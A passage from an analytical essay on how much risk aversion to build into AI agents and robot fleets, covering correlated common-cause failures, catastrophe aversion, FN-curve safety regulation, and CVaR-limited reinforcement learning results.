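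Developers also have options between copying the user and imposing one setting. They could let an agent learn from its user but exclude reckless attitudes, or offer several agents with different fixed attitudes and publish how each has performed. The paper compares these limits to those for drivers, who may reasonably differ in caution but may not drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

Buchak recommends that developers choose caution when they don't know what the user prefers. Clatterbuck and colleagues question this because it treats exposing people to a loss as worse than depriving them of a chance of gain, which in their view already assumes a strong aversion to risk. Their objection works well for investments, where the same client stands to gain or lose, but it is less convincing for a delivery robot, because the pedestrian it might injure gets little or none of the gain.

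They also think that repetition weakens the case for caution. Their example is a bet that wins $1,000 or loses $750, which many people would refuse once but might accept 100 times. They say the winnings would approach $250 per bet, but the correct figure is $125, and 100 bets would still lose money about 7% of the time. They warn that risk-averse people could be left behind if AI agents multiply the number of important decisions. However, they note that automated systems are often correlated, which undermines the argument from repetition, and they cite sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading.

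### When every copy has the same fault

Repetition supports risk neutrality if the episodes are independent, there are enough of them, their values simply add up, and no failure stops the later ones. Thoma assumes independence in both of her cases. But the designer faces thousands of choices at once because one program controls all the cars, and cars that share a program are unlikely to make mistakes independently.

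Correlation, ρ, measures how far the costs of two episodes tend to rise and fall together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step. Suppose that every pair of n episodes has the same correlation and each episode has a standard deviation of σ. The variance of the total is then nσ² from the episodes themselves plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the average:

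$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

As n grows, the second term under the square root disappears, but ρ remains. For the high-variance policy, σ is 30, and the standard deviation of the average cost is:

| Correlation | 100 episodes | 10,000 episodes | 1,000,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

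If the correlation between episodes is 0.1, the average over a million episodes is no steadier than the average over ten independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.001, which would be hard to detect in a small test, limits the steadiness of the average to that of 1,000 independent episodes.

Identical software makes failures correlated because every copy responds to the same conditions in the same way. Human drivers also have more accidents in fog, but they differ in eyesight, habits and attention. If a software update made every robot in a fleet fail to recognise pedestrians in dark raincoats, the fault would cause no collisions on dry days, but many robots would hit someone on wet days. When one fault makes many copies of a system fail together, engineers call it a *common-cause failure*.

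If half the days are wet, and 20% of episodes are severe on wet days and none on dry days, the average rate is still 10%. Two episodes on the same day have a correlation of about 0.11. A large fleet's average cost per episode is close to 20 on a wet day and close to 0 on a dry one. Adding robots doesn't bring that average closer to 10, but running the fleet for many days does if the weather varies.

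Repetition doesn't cancel the risk if the uncertainty is about the software itself. Suppose again that the designer thinks the severe rate is either 0% or 20%, with equal probability. For the designer, any two episodes have a correlation of 0.11, because the same unknown rate applies to both. After 10,000 episodes the average cost will be near 0 or near 20. The exponential measure doesn't become less cautious as episodes accumulate, and this is easier to defend if the designer uses it to guard against a wrong failure rate.

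An error shared by all the rescues makes the gamble much riskier. Suppose the centre's software estimates a 50% chance of success at the second accident, but the true rate is either 30% or 70% for all rescues, with equal probability. The gamble still saves 150 people on average over 100 rescues. But if the rate is 30%, it will probably save fewer than 100, so the overall chance of doing worse than the certain rescues rises from 0.04% to about 39%. As the number of rescues grows, that chance approaches 50%, because at a rate of 30% the gamble saves an average of 0.9 people each time, while a certain rescue saves one.

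A person who judges policies by expected harm would still gamble, because correlation doesn't change the average. But Thoma's argument was meant to show that even someone who allows for risk aversion should be risk-neutral when deciding for thousands of machines. If the machines' outcomes aren't independent, a regulator can reasonably be cautious about the total harm for the same reason a user is cautious about one choice.

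The regulator can also try to reduce the correlation. Stefánsson suspects that if a firm buys 100 laptops, most people would skip the warranty, since the savings will almost certainly exceed the repair bills if the laptops break down independently. He considers independence a reasonable assumption when quality control is thorough. Installing an update in a few robots first would give the company a chance to find a shared fault before it reaches the rest. This works only if the fault shows up during the trial, and a fault that depends on rare weather may not.

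### Failures that end the activity

Repetition also can't average out a failure that ends the sequence. Samuelson notes that a run of bad luck can ruin even a casino, which has the odds in its favour. His colleague's bets carry the same risk for a player with little money. Someone who starts with $300 and must stop when it runs out has about a 24% chance of going broke during the 100 bets, while someone with unlimited credit would finish all 100 with a loss only once in 2,300 attempts. Starting with $1,000 lowers the chance of going broke to about 0.8%.

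When results multiply, repetition can be harmful even if no single result ends the process. Suppose a bet adds 50% to your wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. Each toss raises your expected wealth by 5%, but one head and one tail leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what you had. Collins describes this in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* as a loss of about 5% per toss over time. After 100 tosses, only about 14% of people would have more than they started with. This matters to a company that reinvests its earnings, but injuries in separate deliveries normally add up instead of multiplying.

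A severe accident can end a delivery service if it bankrupts the company or leads the city to ban its robots. If the chance of such an accident is 0.1% per episode, the chance of surviving 1,000 episodes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of surviving 10,000 is about one in 22,000.

Suppose one policy earns 100 units per delivery and has this 0.1% chance of ending the service, while another earns 90 and carries no such risk. If the company plans 10,000 deliveries, the riskier policy will complete about 1,000 on average and earn about 100,000 units, while the safer one earns 900,000. A risk-neutral company should therefore choose the safer policy, even if it ignores the harm itself. The longer the company plans to operate, the more future income it puts at risk with each delivery. For a trial of 100 deliveries, the riskier policy earns more on average, about 9,500 units against 9,000,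 but the safer policy earns more if the company plans more than about 215.

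## Whether harm to many people at once is worse

A fault that many robots share can kill many people on the same day. Some people consider one accident with 100 deaths worse than 100 accidents with one death each. If they are right, a designer has a reason to reduce the variance in total deaths, even when doing so doesn't lower the expected number. This reason doesn't come from what each victim loses, because a person who dies with 99 others loses no more than a person who dies alone.

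*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), a research review, defines *catastrophe aversion* as a preference for the narrower spread of deaths when the expected number is the same, and calls the opposite preference *catastrophe acceptance*. People who would stay in lane in Thoma's lane-changing case have a strong form of catastrophe aversion, because they accept more deaths on average to rule out killing two people.

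### One expected death among 100 people

Suppose that 100 people face a danger that will kill one of them on average. The deaths could come about in several ways:

| Arrangement | Each person's risk | Variance in deaths | CVaR 0.1 of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone runs an independent risk | 1% | 0.99 | 3.0 |
| Either all 100 die together or nobody does | 1% | 99 | 10 |
| One named person dies for certain | 100% for one, 0% for the rest | 0 | 1 |
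| One person, drawn by lot, dies for certain | 1% | 0 | 1 |

Linking everyone's fate raises the variance from 0.99 to 99 without changing anyone's risk. Once the risks are separated, a designer can remove the remaining variance only by ensuring that exactly one person dies, which means choosing a victim. CVaR 0.1 also favours this choice.

The reason is simple when the risks are independent. If D is the number of deaths and pᵢ is the risk to person i, then

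$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = \mathbb{E}[D] - \sum_i p_i^2$$

If the expected number of deaths is fixed, the variance falls when fewer people bear more of the risk, because the sum of the squared risks rises. A learner penalised for variance in total deaths would therefore gain by concentrating the danger on a few pedestrians. The gain is tiny when individual risks are small. If 50 of the 100 people each face a 2% risk and the others face none, the variance falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. Nearly all the variance in a large disaster comes from correlation between deaths, and a designer can reduce that correlation without exposing anyone to more risk than their neighbours.

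### Equal risks and fair chances

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that a preference for equal risks conflicts with aversion to catastrophes. An example with two people is enough to show why. Suppose the badness of an outcome depends only on the number of deaths, and let b(n) be the badness of n deaths, with b(0) = 0.

- Unequal risks: one person has a 2% risk and the other has none. The expected badness is 0.02 b(1).
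- Equal risks: each person has an independent 1% risk. Exactly one dies with a probability of 1.98%, and both die with a probability of 0.01%. The expected badness is 0.0198 b(1) + 0.0001 b(2).

The expected number of deaths is 0.02 in both cases. Equal risks are better only if b(2) is less than 2b(1), so anyone who prefers them must treat two deaths as less than twice as bad as one. Someone who is averse to catastrophes thinks two deaths are more than twice as bad as one.

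Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent. Both preferences can be satisfied when they aren't. For example, drawing one victim by lot gives everyone the same risk and rules out a second death. Rheinberger and Treich cite later work that extends the conflict to dependent risks, provided that moving risk from a more exposed person to a less exposed one doesn't make their fates less correlated. A company that can spread the risk and also make people's fates less correlated may therefore be able to satisfy both preferences.

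The lottery also shows that a count of deaths leaves out how the victim is chosen. A named victim and a victim drawn by lot produce the same distribution of deaths, so the mean, the variance and CVaR are the same in both cases. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case to criticise the utilitarian way of adding up people's welfare. Suppose one of two people must die, and either death would be equally bad. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin to decide who dies is exactly as good as picking the second person. Diamond thought the coin toss was better, because it gives the second person a fair chance.

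A defender of expected utility can answer that unfair treatment is a harm, and that the designer should count it along with the death. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) does something similar, using one utility function that includes the number of deaths and, separately, the fairness of the risks and the fairness of the eventual deaths. The designer then no longer has to express a concern for equal risks through how bad two deaths are, which caused the trouble in Keeney's proof.

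Fairness doesn't clearly support catastrophe aversion, though. Rheinberger and Treich compare a coin toss that kills one of two people with one that kills both or neither. Utilitarians and both ex ante and ex post prioritarians are indifferent, because they value each person's fate separately and each person has a 50% chance of dying either way. People who dislike inequality between those who live and those who die may even prefer the second toss, because both people meet the same fate. A rule that treats joint deaths as worse has to let the badness of one person's death depend on how many others die. Many scholars object to that, because the judgment of a policy could then depend on people it doesn't affect.

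### Limits on frequency and deaths

Regulators of chemical plants and similar sites have long set limits on large accidents. They draw an *FN curve*, which shows how often per year a site could have an accident that kills N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies by ten. A straight line on the chart marks the limit:

$$F(N) = \frac{k}{N^{a}}$$

If the slope is −1 (a = 1), an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. A site where only one size of accident is possible is therefore allowed the same expected number of deaths, whatever that size is. If the slope is −2, the larger accident must be a hundred times as rare. Rheinberger and Treich interpret any slope steeper than −1 as catastrophe-averse.

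In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed a single point on such a line. An accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if it was expected more than once in 5,000 years. HSE based this on the chemical and fuel sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warned that the limit might not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or crushes in stadiums. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major hazard sites, extended the point into a line by assuming a slope of −1.

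The Dutch used a steeper line. Its values for each installation fall by a factor of 100 for every tenfold increase in deaths, according to an annex to a local plan on Ruimtelijkeplannen.nl, the national planning website.

| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended from 50 deaths | Dutch orientation value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
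| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The gap looks enormous partly because the British figures mark the limit of what is tolerable. HSE's inspectors assumed that risks became broadly acceptable at a level 100 times lower. That lower level equals the Dutch value at ten deaths, but at 1,000 deaths the Dutch value is still 100 times stricter, entirely because the slopes differ.

Neither country treats its line as an absolute limit. A Dutch decree, the Staatsblad's *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2004), required authorities to state the group risk, meaning the chance that at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people would die, when justifying a permit. But group risk never had a hard legal limit, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for local officials. The law did set a hard limit on the risk of death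 at any one place, and no home could stand where that risk exceeded one in a million per year. Dutch law was therefore stricter about the risk to each individual than about how many people one accident might kill.

It has since moved further from the curve. The Environment and Planning Act took effect on 1 January 2024, according to the municipal gazette Gemeenteblad (2024). Authorities must still consider the chance that ten or more people die, but *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), says that the act no longer prescribes the FN curve. Planners now map "attention areas" around dangerous sites, where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. The 2020 briefing attributes the change to an evaluation, which found that the curve didn't match how officials and residents think about risk.

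Some provinces still use the old values. A policy rule in Provinciaal blad (2023) keeps them as a reference for permits under the new act, and Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) uses them to define which building plans fall under one of its rules.

HSE also moved away from weighting large accidents more heavily. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors that researchers had recently questioned explicit aversion to scale, and that it preferred to measure a site's risk by expected deaths. It also said it did not enforce reductions in purely societal risks.

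Concern about large accidents entered British practice in another way. Operators must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says this judgement should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". An inspector could therefore demand more spending to prevent a disaster than to prevent the same expected number of deaths in small accidents, even though the line had a slope of −1.

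### Why a limit line can be inconsistent

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that such lines lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. The verdict on a site depends only on the point where its FN-curve comes closest to the line, or exceeds it by most.

Suppose a very lenient line allows accidents with N or more deaths at a combined rate of up to 1/N per year. At one site, an accident that kills 1,000 people happens at a rate of 0.0011 per year, and there are no other accidents. This is 10% over the line, so the regulator rejects the site. A second site has the same accident at a rate of 0.001 per year, but also has accidents that kill 100 people at a rate of 0.009, ten people at 0.09 and one person at 0.9. Its curve touches the line at four points but never crosses it, so the regulator accepts the site.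 The accepted site averages 3.7 deaths per year, compared with 1.1 at the rejected site.

The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines sites. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example in which one system has accidents that kill ten people at a rate of 0.1 per year, and another has accidents that kill 100 at a rate of 0.01. Each is exactly at the limit of 1/N. For the two together, the limit should double to 2/N. But accidents with ten or more deaths now have a rate of 0.11, against a limit of 0.2, and accidents with 100 have a rate of 0.01, against a limit of 0.02. The pair reaches only 55% of its limit, although neither system has become safer. If the regulator leaves the limit at 1/N, the pair is 10% over it. In both cases, the result depends on whether the regulator treats the same equipment as one system or two.

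Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, which is the sum of each accident's badness multiplied by its frequency. If an accident with n deaths has a badness of n raised to the power γ, the combined score of two systems is always the sum of their separate scores. Evans and Verlander object to the line but not to aversion to catastrophes, which a regulator can still express by setting γ above 1.

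The usual reply is that the lines are only guides. HSE described its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and the Dutch value has prompted officials to explain a decision without determining it. This reply is good where crossing the line leads to closer scrutiny of the whole distribution of accidents, but weaker where the line decides the matter. Rheinberger and Treich describe regulators who discard every option that fails the limit before comparing the costs and benefits of the rest. These regulators would never look closely at the rejected site that kills 1.1 people per year. Even where the line is only a guide, scrutiny can go to the wrong place if an owner can get under the line by describing one site as two.

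### What people say when asked

Most surveys suggest that a steep limit line would not reflect public opinion. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies published between 1981 and 2012. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken the opposite view in 1975, when it wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones, even when the small ones did much more harm in total.

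In a study of the London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% thought the single accident was worse, while 67% thought the separate accidents were. When they had to allocate a safety budget, 23% preferred to spend it on preventing large accidents.

Other studies used choices like those in the example of 100 people. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked 118 people to choose between independent 1% risks for 100 people and the certain death of one of them, whose identity nobody yet knew. Of the 118, 100 chose the certain death, which has the lower variance. But when Keller and Sarin asked the same question, 42 of 53 people chose the independent risks.

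Keller and Sarin also described 100 islanders who each had a 15% chance of dying from a disease. A limited supply of serum could cut everyone's risk to 10%, or cut it to 5% for the 50 northerners and leave the 50 southerners at 15%. Ten people would die on average either way. All but one of the 53 participants chose the equal doses, although these give a slightly higher variance in deaths, 9 against 8.75. They also said which option was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly. This looks like a preference for equal risks, which leads to a wider spread of deaths, as Keeney's proof implies. It is poor evidence that anyone prefers large accidents for their own sake.

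People's attitude to this kind of risk also depends on how the question is worded, so a regulator could get a mandate for either attitude by choosing the wording. In a problem by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Under one programme, 400 people are certain to die. Under the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. When the description mentioned deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When it mentioned lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. Druckman later found that 23% chose the certain result when the description mentioned only deaths, 68% when it mentioned only lives saved, and 43%, about midway between, when it mentioned both.

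Catastrophe aversion appears mainly among officials and in questions about nuclear power. Hubert and colleagues found it to be strong in 22 senior French administrators, but they were responsible for local safety and may have been thinking of their duties. Itaoka and colleagues found it in a survey on nuclear accidents. Rheinberger found the reverse in choices about road accidents. He estimated γ at 0.84, which makes an accident with 100 deaths only about 48 times as bad as an accident with one. In Sweden, Carlsson and colleagues found that members of the public preferred to prevent frequent single deaths, while about 40% of administrators took each side and 20% were indifferent.

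These answers are weak guides to how regulators should treat large accidents. The choices were hypothetical, and participants usually ignored what safety would cost. Some of the pattern may come from psychophysical numbing, the tendency to react less to each further death as the total rises. Numbing may explain why someone rates 100 deaths as 48 times as bad as one, but it doesn't justify giving the later victims less weight. Rheinberger's participants also tended to blame the planner for repeated small accidents and to attribute rare large ones to chance, which is a judgement about responsibility more than about deaths. The surveys do undermine the argument that the public demands a steep line.

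### Deaths and the damage around them

Many convincing examples of catastrophe aversion involve more than the number of deaths. The US president and vice-president travel separately so that one crash cannot kill both. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the opposite advice to a family of four who must fly when one of four aircraft has a fatal defect and nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, exactly one dies. If they fly together, there is a 25% chance that all four die. The expected number of deaths is one either way, but flying together raises the variance from 0 to 3. Schelling still thought they should fly together, because almost nobody in the family would then be left to grieve for the others. The best arrangement depends on how the deaths would affect the survivors, since the country needs one of its two leaders to survive and the family dreads being parted.

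The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar judgement about a much larger disaster. He compares a one-in-a-million chance that 200 million people die with the certain death of 200. The expected number of deaths is 200 in both cases, but he would give priority to preventing the first, because losing about two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. After such a loss, society might no longer be able to feed or govern the survivors.

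Someone who judges policies by expected harm can agree with all of this. Suppose an accident that kills 100 people also closes hospitals and cuts off deliveries of medicine, and this damage is as bad as 50 more deaths. A 1% chance of the accident then has an expected harm equivalent to 1.5 deaths, compared with 1 for separate risks that cause no such disruption. The designer should separate the risks because that lowers expected harm, even if the designer doesn't dislike variance. Finding out whether a person is averse to joint deaths as such would require asking about two cases with the same wider damage, which few of the surveys did.

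Regulators partly recognise the distinction. The 2020 Dutch briefing describes group risk as a measure of social disruption. HSE's guidance to inspectors separates *societal risk*, the relation between how often accidents happen and how many people they affect, from *societal concern*, which also includes public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. The number of deaths is a crude measure of disruption and concern, because a power failure that kills nobody can disrupt a city more than a coach crash that kills 30.

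Small accidents can also damage public trust. In the late 1990s, gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide poisoning killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, a risk below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. The deaths still caused public concern, particularly where landlords had put tenants at risk to avoid paying for a simple safety check, and HSE responded with firm enforcement.

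## What it costs to cut the tail in trained controllers

In the running example, the low-variance policy earns a tenth less return. Someone who accepts that loss still needs to know whether a learner can find such a policy, and whether the actual loss is similar. Researchers have trained many controllers in simulators with limits on the tail of episode cost. The loss in return ranged from almost nothing to nearly everything, depending on the task and the controller used for comparison.

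### How a learner limits the tail

Several of these controllers build on an algorithm that Yang and colleagues first published in 2021 and later extended. It adapts the usual Lagrangian method, which raises a weight on cost while the mean is over budget:

1. A neural network called a critic predicts the distribution of future costs for any situation and action. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean.
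2. The learner computes the CVaR of that distribution.
3. The learner raises the weight on cost while CVaR is over the budget and lowers it while CVaR is under. It adjusts the policy to maximise expected return minus the weight times CVaR.

Tetteh and Fleming mention a 2025 extension of such methods to a wider family of risk measures, optimised certainty equivalents.

Yang and colleagues built two versions of the critic. The Gaussian version learns the mean and variance of future cost and assumes costs follow a bell curve. The quantile version learns the cost at every percentile, so it can represent a distribution of any shape. To find CVaR 0.1, it samples percentiles between the 90th and the 100th and averages their costs.

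Both versions compute CVaR separately for each situation and adjust the weight on cost according to the average, which can miss differences between episodes. Suppose that under the high-variance policy, one starting layout in ten always leads to a cost of 100 and the others always lead to 0. Each layout's cost is certain, so its CVaR equals that cost, and the average CVaR across layouts is 10. With a budget of 25, the learner would lower the weight on cost, even though the worst 10% of episodes have a cost of 100.

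*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) instead sets the weight from the total costs of recent episodes. This is meant to stop a critic's errors from keeping the penalty too low, but it also makes the weight respond to differences between layouts.

### The bell-curve shortcut

The Gaussian version uses the bell-curve formula, the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations, which puts the high-variance policy's CVaR 0.1 at 63 instead of 100. A designer with a budget of 70 would therefore wrongly accept that policy. The formula also gives 63 for the rare-disaster policy, which has the same mean and variance, but this overstates the true figure of 19. For that policy's worst 0.1% of episodes, the formula gives 111 when the true figure is 958.

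Yang and colleagues tested the shortcut in a simple game where the cost is the traces that spies leave on each mission. When every spy went on 100 missions, the total cost was close to a bell curve, and both the Gaussian and quantile versions of the critic kept CVaR 0.1 within budget. In a second game, spies who had learned too little retired after five missions, so the costs formed two clusters, as they do under the high-variance policy. The Gaussian version went over budget, but the quantile version did not.

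The Gaussian version also failed on two harder robot tasks with a cost budget of 25. Its policies had mean costs between 37 and 65, yet the weight on cost soon settled at a low value. Yang and colleagues think the critic underestimated the costs, putting them below the budget, so training did not push the policy to become safer.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, kept the mean and variance but dropped the bell curve. They used Cantelli's inequality, which gives the highest possible chance of exceeding a limit for any distribution with a given mean μ and standard deviation σ. To guarantee that at most a share ε of episodes exceeds the budget d, the learner keeps

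$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}} \le d$$

When ε is 0.1, the square root is 3. The left-hand side is also the highest CVaR that any distribution with that mean and variance can have, so it can be compared with the other figures:

| Policy | True CVaR 0.1 | Bell-curve formula | Cantelli bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-variance | 14 | 17 | 22 |
| High-variance | 100 | 63 | 100 |
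| Rare-disaster | 19 | 63 | 100 |

The bound is exact for the high-variance policy, which has the worst tail possible for its mean and variance. It never understates CVaR, but it overstates the CVaR of the rare-disaster policy by a factor of five. A learner that relies on the bound will therefore reject some policies that meet the designer's real requirement.

In one of Tangri and Calliess's tasks, the share of episodes that went over budget was about two million times what a bell curve would have predicted. In another, it was about 30,000 times the prediction.

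### Bad tails in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tails of five standard algorithms that limit only the mean. They used three simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, in which a robot has to reach a goal or press a button without entering danger zones. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, the budget was 25, and each trained policy ran for 100 test episodes. Across the nine combinations of algorithm and task that they report, CVaR 0.1 ranged from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. The highest figure comes from a single training run, in which the robot earned no return.

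Eight of the nine combinations exceeded the budget on the mean as well, so anyone who judged them by expected harm would have rejected them without looking at the tail. Those eight therefore aren't hidden dangers of the kind in the running example. The ninth stayed within the budget on the mean, but its return was only 2.9.

They then tried four ways of tightening the limit, in 38 training runs on two of the tasks:

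- Predict where the robot can still avoid a violation, and pursue return only there.
- Show the controller how much of its budget is left, and replace its reward with a penalty once it has overspent.
- Set the weight on cost from the ten most recent episodes, using either their CVaR or their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation.
- Penalise each action by the tail of its predicted costs, using a quantile critic.

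None of the methods worked. On the task studied most, a stronger penalty drove return towards zero, while CVaR 0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On the other task, the two methods tested left return near zero and CVaR 0.1 between 200 and 420.

A robot that hardly attempts its task can still have such a bad tail, possibly because every step in a danger zone adds one to the cost, so a robot that stops inside a zone can run up hundreds of units. Yang and colleagues saw robots get stuck like this early in training. Tetteh and Fleming suggest another reason is that the danger zones lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing danger also penalizes doing the task.

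They also varied the number of danger zones, with one training run for each number:

| Danger zones | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397 |

The policy for one danger zone is the closest match to the high-variance policy. It had a high return, and its mean cost was almost certainly within budget. The mean would have been at most 26.6 even if every episode within the budget had a cost of 25. But its worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of 41, so a limit of 25 on CVaR 0.1 would exclude it.

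McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) had more success with navigation in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained for five million steps, compared with Tetteh and Fleming's one million. During training, their method steers the robot towards actions that might turn out better than current estimates suggest. On a modified version of one of those tasks, with shorter episodes and a budget of 10, it kept CVaR 0.5 at 8.9.

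The learner in *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026), trained for ten million steps, compares recent episode costs with a distribution the designer has specified as safe. If the two differ too much, it stops optimizing for return and only reduces cost until they agree again. On the original task, 98.7% of episodes late in training stayed within the cost budget of 25.

Tetteh and Fleming's failures may therefore be partly due to short training. But neither result shows that a learner can keep the worst 10% within budget. McCarthy and colleagues limited the worst half of episodes, and the mean of the worst quarter was 12.4, above their budget. Chemingui and colleagues count every cost above the budget as equal to the budget, so the remaining 1.3% of episodes could have exceeded it by 1 or by 900.

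### Good tails in locomotion

Tetteh and Fleming got much better results on four tasks in which a simulated body learns to run. The cost in these tasks is the number of steps on which the body exceeds a speed limit. Their method, OQ-SAC, combines a quantile critic with a fixed weight on CVaR and a form of McCarthy and colleagues' exploration. It kept CVaR 0.1 at or below 25 in every training run on three tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth.

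One of these tasks, Ant, offers a real version of the choice between the two policies:

| Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian, which limits the mean | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| OQ-SAC, which penalises CVaR | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The second policy has a narrower spread of costs than the first but earns 9% less return. Both policies are far inside the budget of 25, so a designer who maximises return within that limit chooses the first, whether the limit is on the mean or on CVaR 0.1. The second policy's mean cost is also less than a third of the first's, so even a risk-neutral designer would prefer it if one step over the speed limit were worse than losing about 127 units of return.

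The 9% difference may not be real. Each figure is an average over three training runs, and the standard deviation of the second policy's returns was 329, larger than the gap of 253. When Keswani and colleagues trained SAC-Lagrangian on the Ant task, it had a return of 1,707 and a mean cost of 13.7. Their own tail-limiting method had a higher return, 3,104, and a lower mean cost, 3.6. But they also changed how the learner estimates reward, so the higher return may have nothing to do with the tail limit.

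On two of the other tasks, when Tetteh and Fleming replaced the CVaR penalty with one on mean cost and changed nothing else, CVaR 0.1 still stayed within budget in all three runs on each task. On Hopper, a one-legged body, this variant's mean return was 1,246, against 877 for the full method, but returns varied so much between runs that the difference may be chance. The variant's weight on cost was fixed, so it is close to the fixed penalty recommended by people who judge policies by expected harm.

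Penalizing the mean can control the tail because CVaR 0.1 is at most ten times the mean, so a mean cost below 2.5 meets the tail budget. A body that can run just under the speed limit can bring its mean cost close to zero with little loss of return, which rules out a severe tail. A navigating robot whose goal lies among danger zones may not be able to reduce its mean cost that far without losing more return.

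Lowering the limit on the mean has the same effect, but it can yield a lower return than other methods. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, SAC-Lagrangian met the tail budget when Tetteh and Fleming trained it with a mean limit of 10 instead of 25. Its return was 1,693, compared with 2,868 for OQ-SAC. This was a single training run. For another algorithm, none of the limits they tried was low enough to meet the tail budget.

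They also tested the Gaussian version of Yang and colleagues' critic, which did badly on three of the four locomotion tasks. On Hopper its CVaR 0.1 was 180, and on Ant it met the budget with a return of −683. But they fixed the weight on cost, which the original algorithm adjusts during training, so this isn't a full test of the original.

Tetteh and Fleming propose that a learner can control the tail when episodes that are both safe and high in return are common. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's test episodes were within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On one navigation task, only 7% of its episodes were both safe and high in return. The proposal partly restates the result, since a policy whose CVaR 0.1 is within budget must keep at least 90% of its episodes within budget.

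The data can't yet support a more informative theory that predicts which tasks allow such policies. The tasks with a safe tail were all locomotion tasks and those without one were all navigation tasks, so any difference between the two groups could explain why only some had one. Most results also come from three training runs, and each tail estimate comes from the ten worst of 100 test episodes.

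### The price in return

All six works include a version of PointGoal, a task in which a robot must reach a series of targets among danger zones. The table leaves out Tetteh and Fleming, whose attempts to bring the tail within budget on this task failed. In each row, the first return belongs to the comparison method and the second to the method that limits the tail:

| Work | What the method limits | What it reports about cost | Compared with | Return |
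|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | CVaR 0.5, at 25 | Mean, CVaR 0.5 | The same method with a limit on the mean | 15.5 → 9.2 |
| McCarthy and colleagues | CVaR 0.5, at 10 | Mean, CVaR 0.5 and 0.25 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 → 34.2 |
| Keswani and colleagues | CVaR, at 25 | Mean only | SAC-Lagrangian | 15.0 → 11.0 |
| Chemingui and colleagues | Distance from a safe distribution of costs, cut off at 25 | Share of episodes within budget | A method that limits the mean | 19.2 → 9.8 |
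| Tangri and Calliess | Chance of exceeding 100, at 2% | Share of episodes over budget | A learner with no limit | 69.0 → 4.0 |

The loss is between 3% and 94%, but the rows measure different things. McCarthy and colleagues' comparison method had a mean cost of 15.5, which exceeded even the limit on the mean, and the tail limit cut that mean by two thirds. Chemingui and colleagues count return only in episodes that stay within budget, and their comparison method did so in about a quarter of episodes. Tangri and Calliess's learner with no limit exceeded the budget in half of its episodes.

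Part of the last loss arises because the Cantelli bound is conservative. With the Cantelli method, only 1.1% of episodes exceeded the budget, when 2% were allowed. A method that limits CVaR averaged 1.5% and met the requirement in the same share of training runs (87%), but scored 6.4, compared with 4.0 for the Cantelli method. In a task with a four-legged robot and a limited battery, the Cantelli method's rate was only 0.2%, a tenth of the allowed rate.

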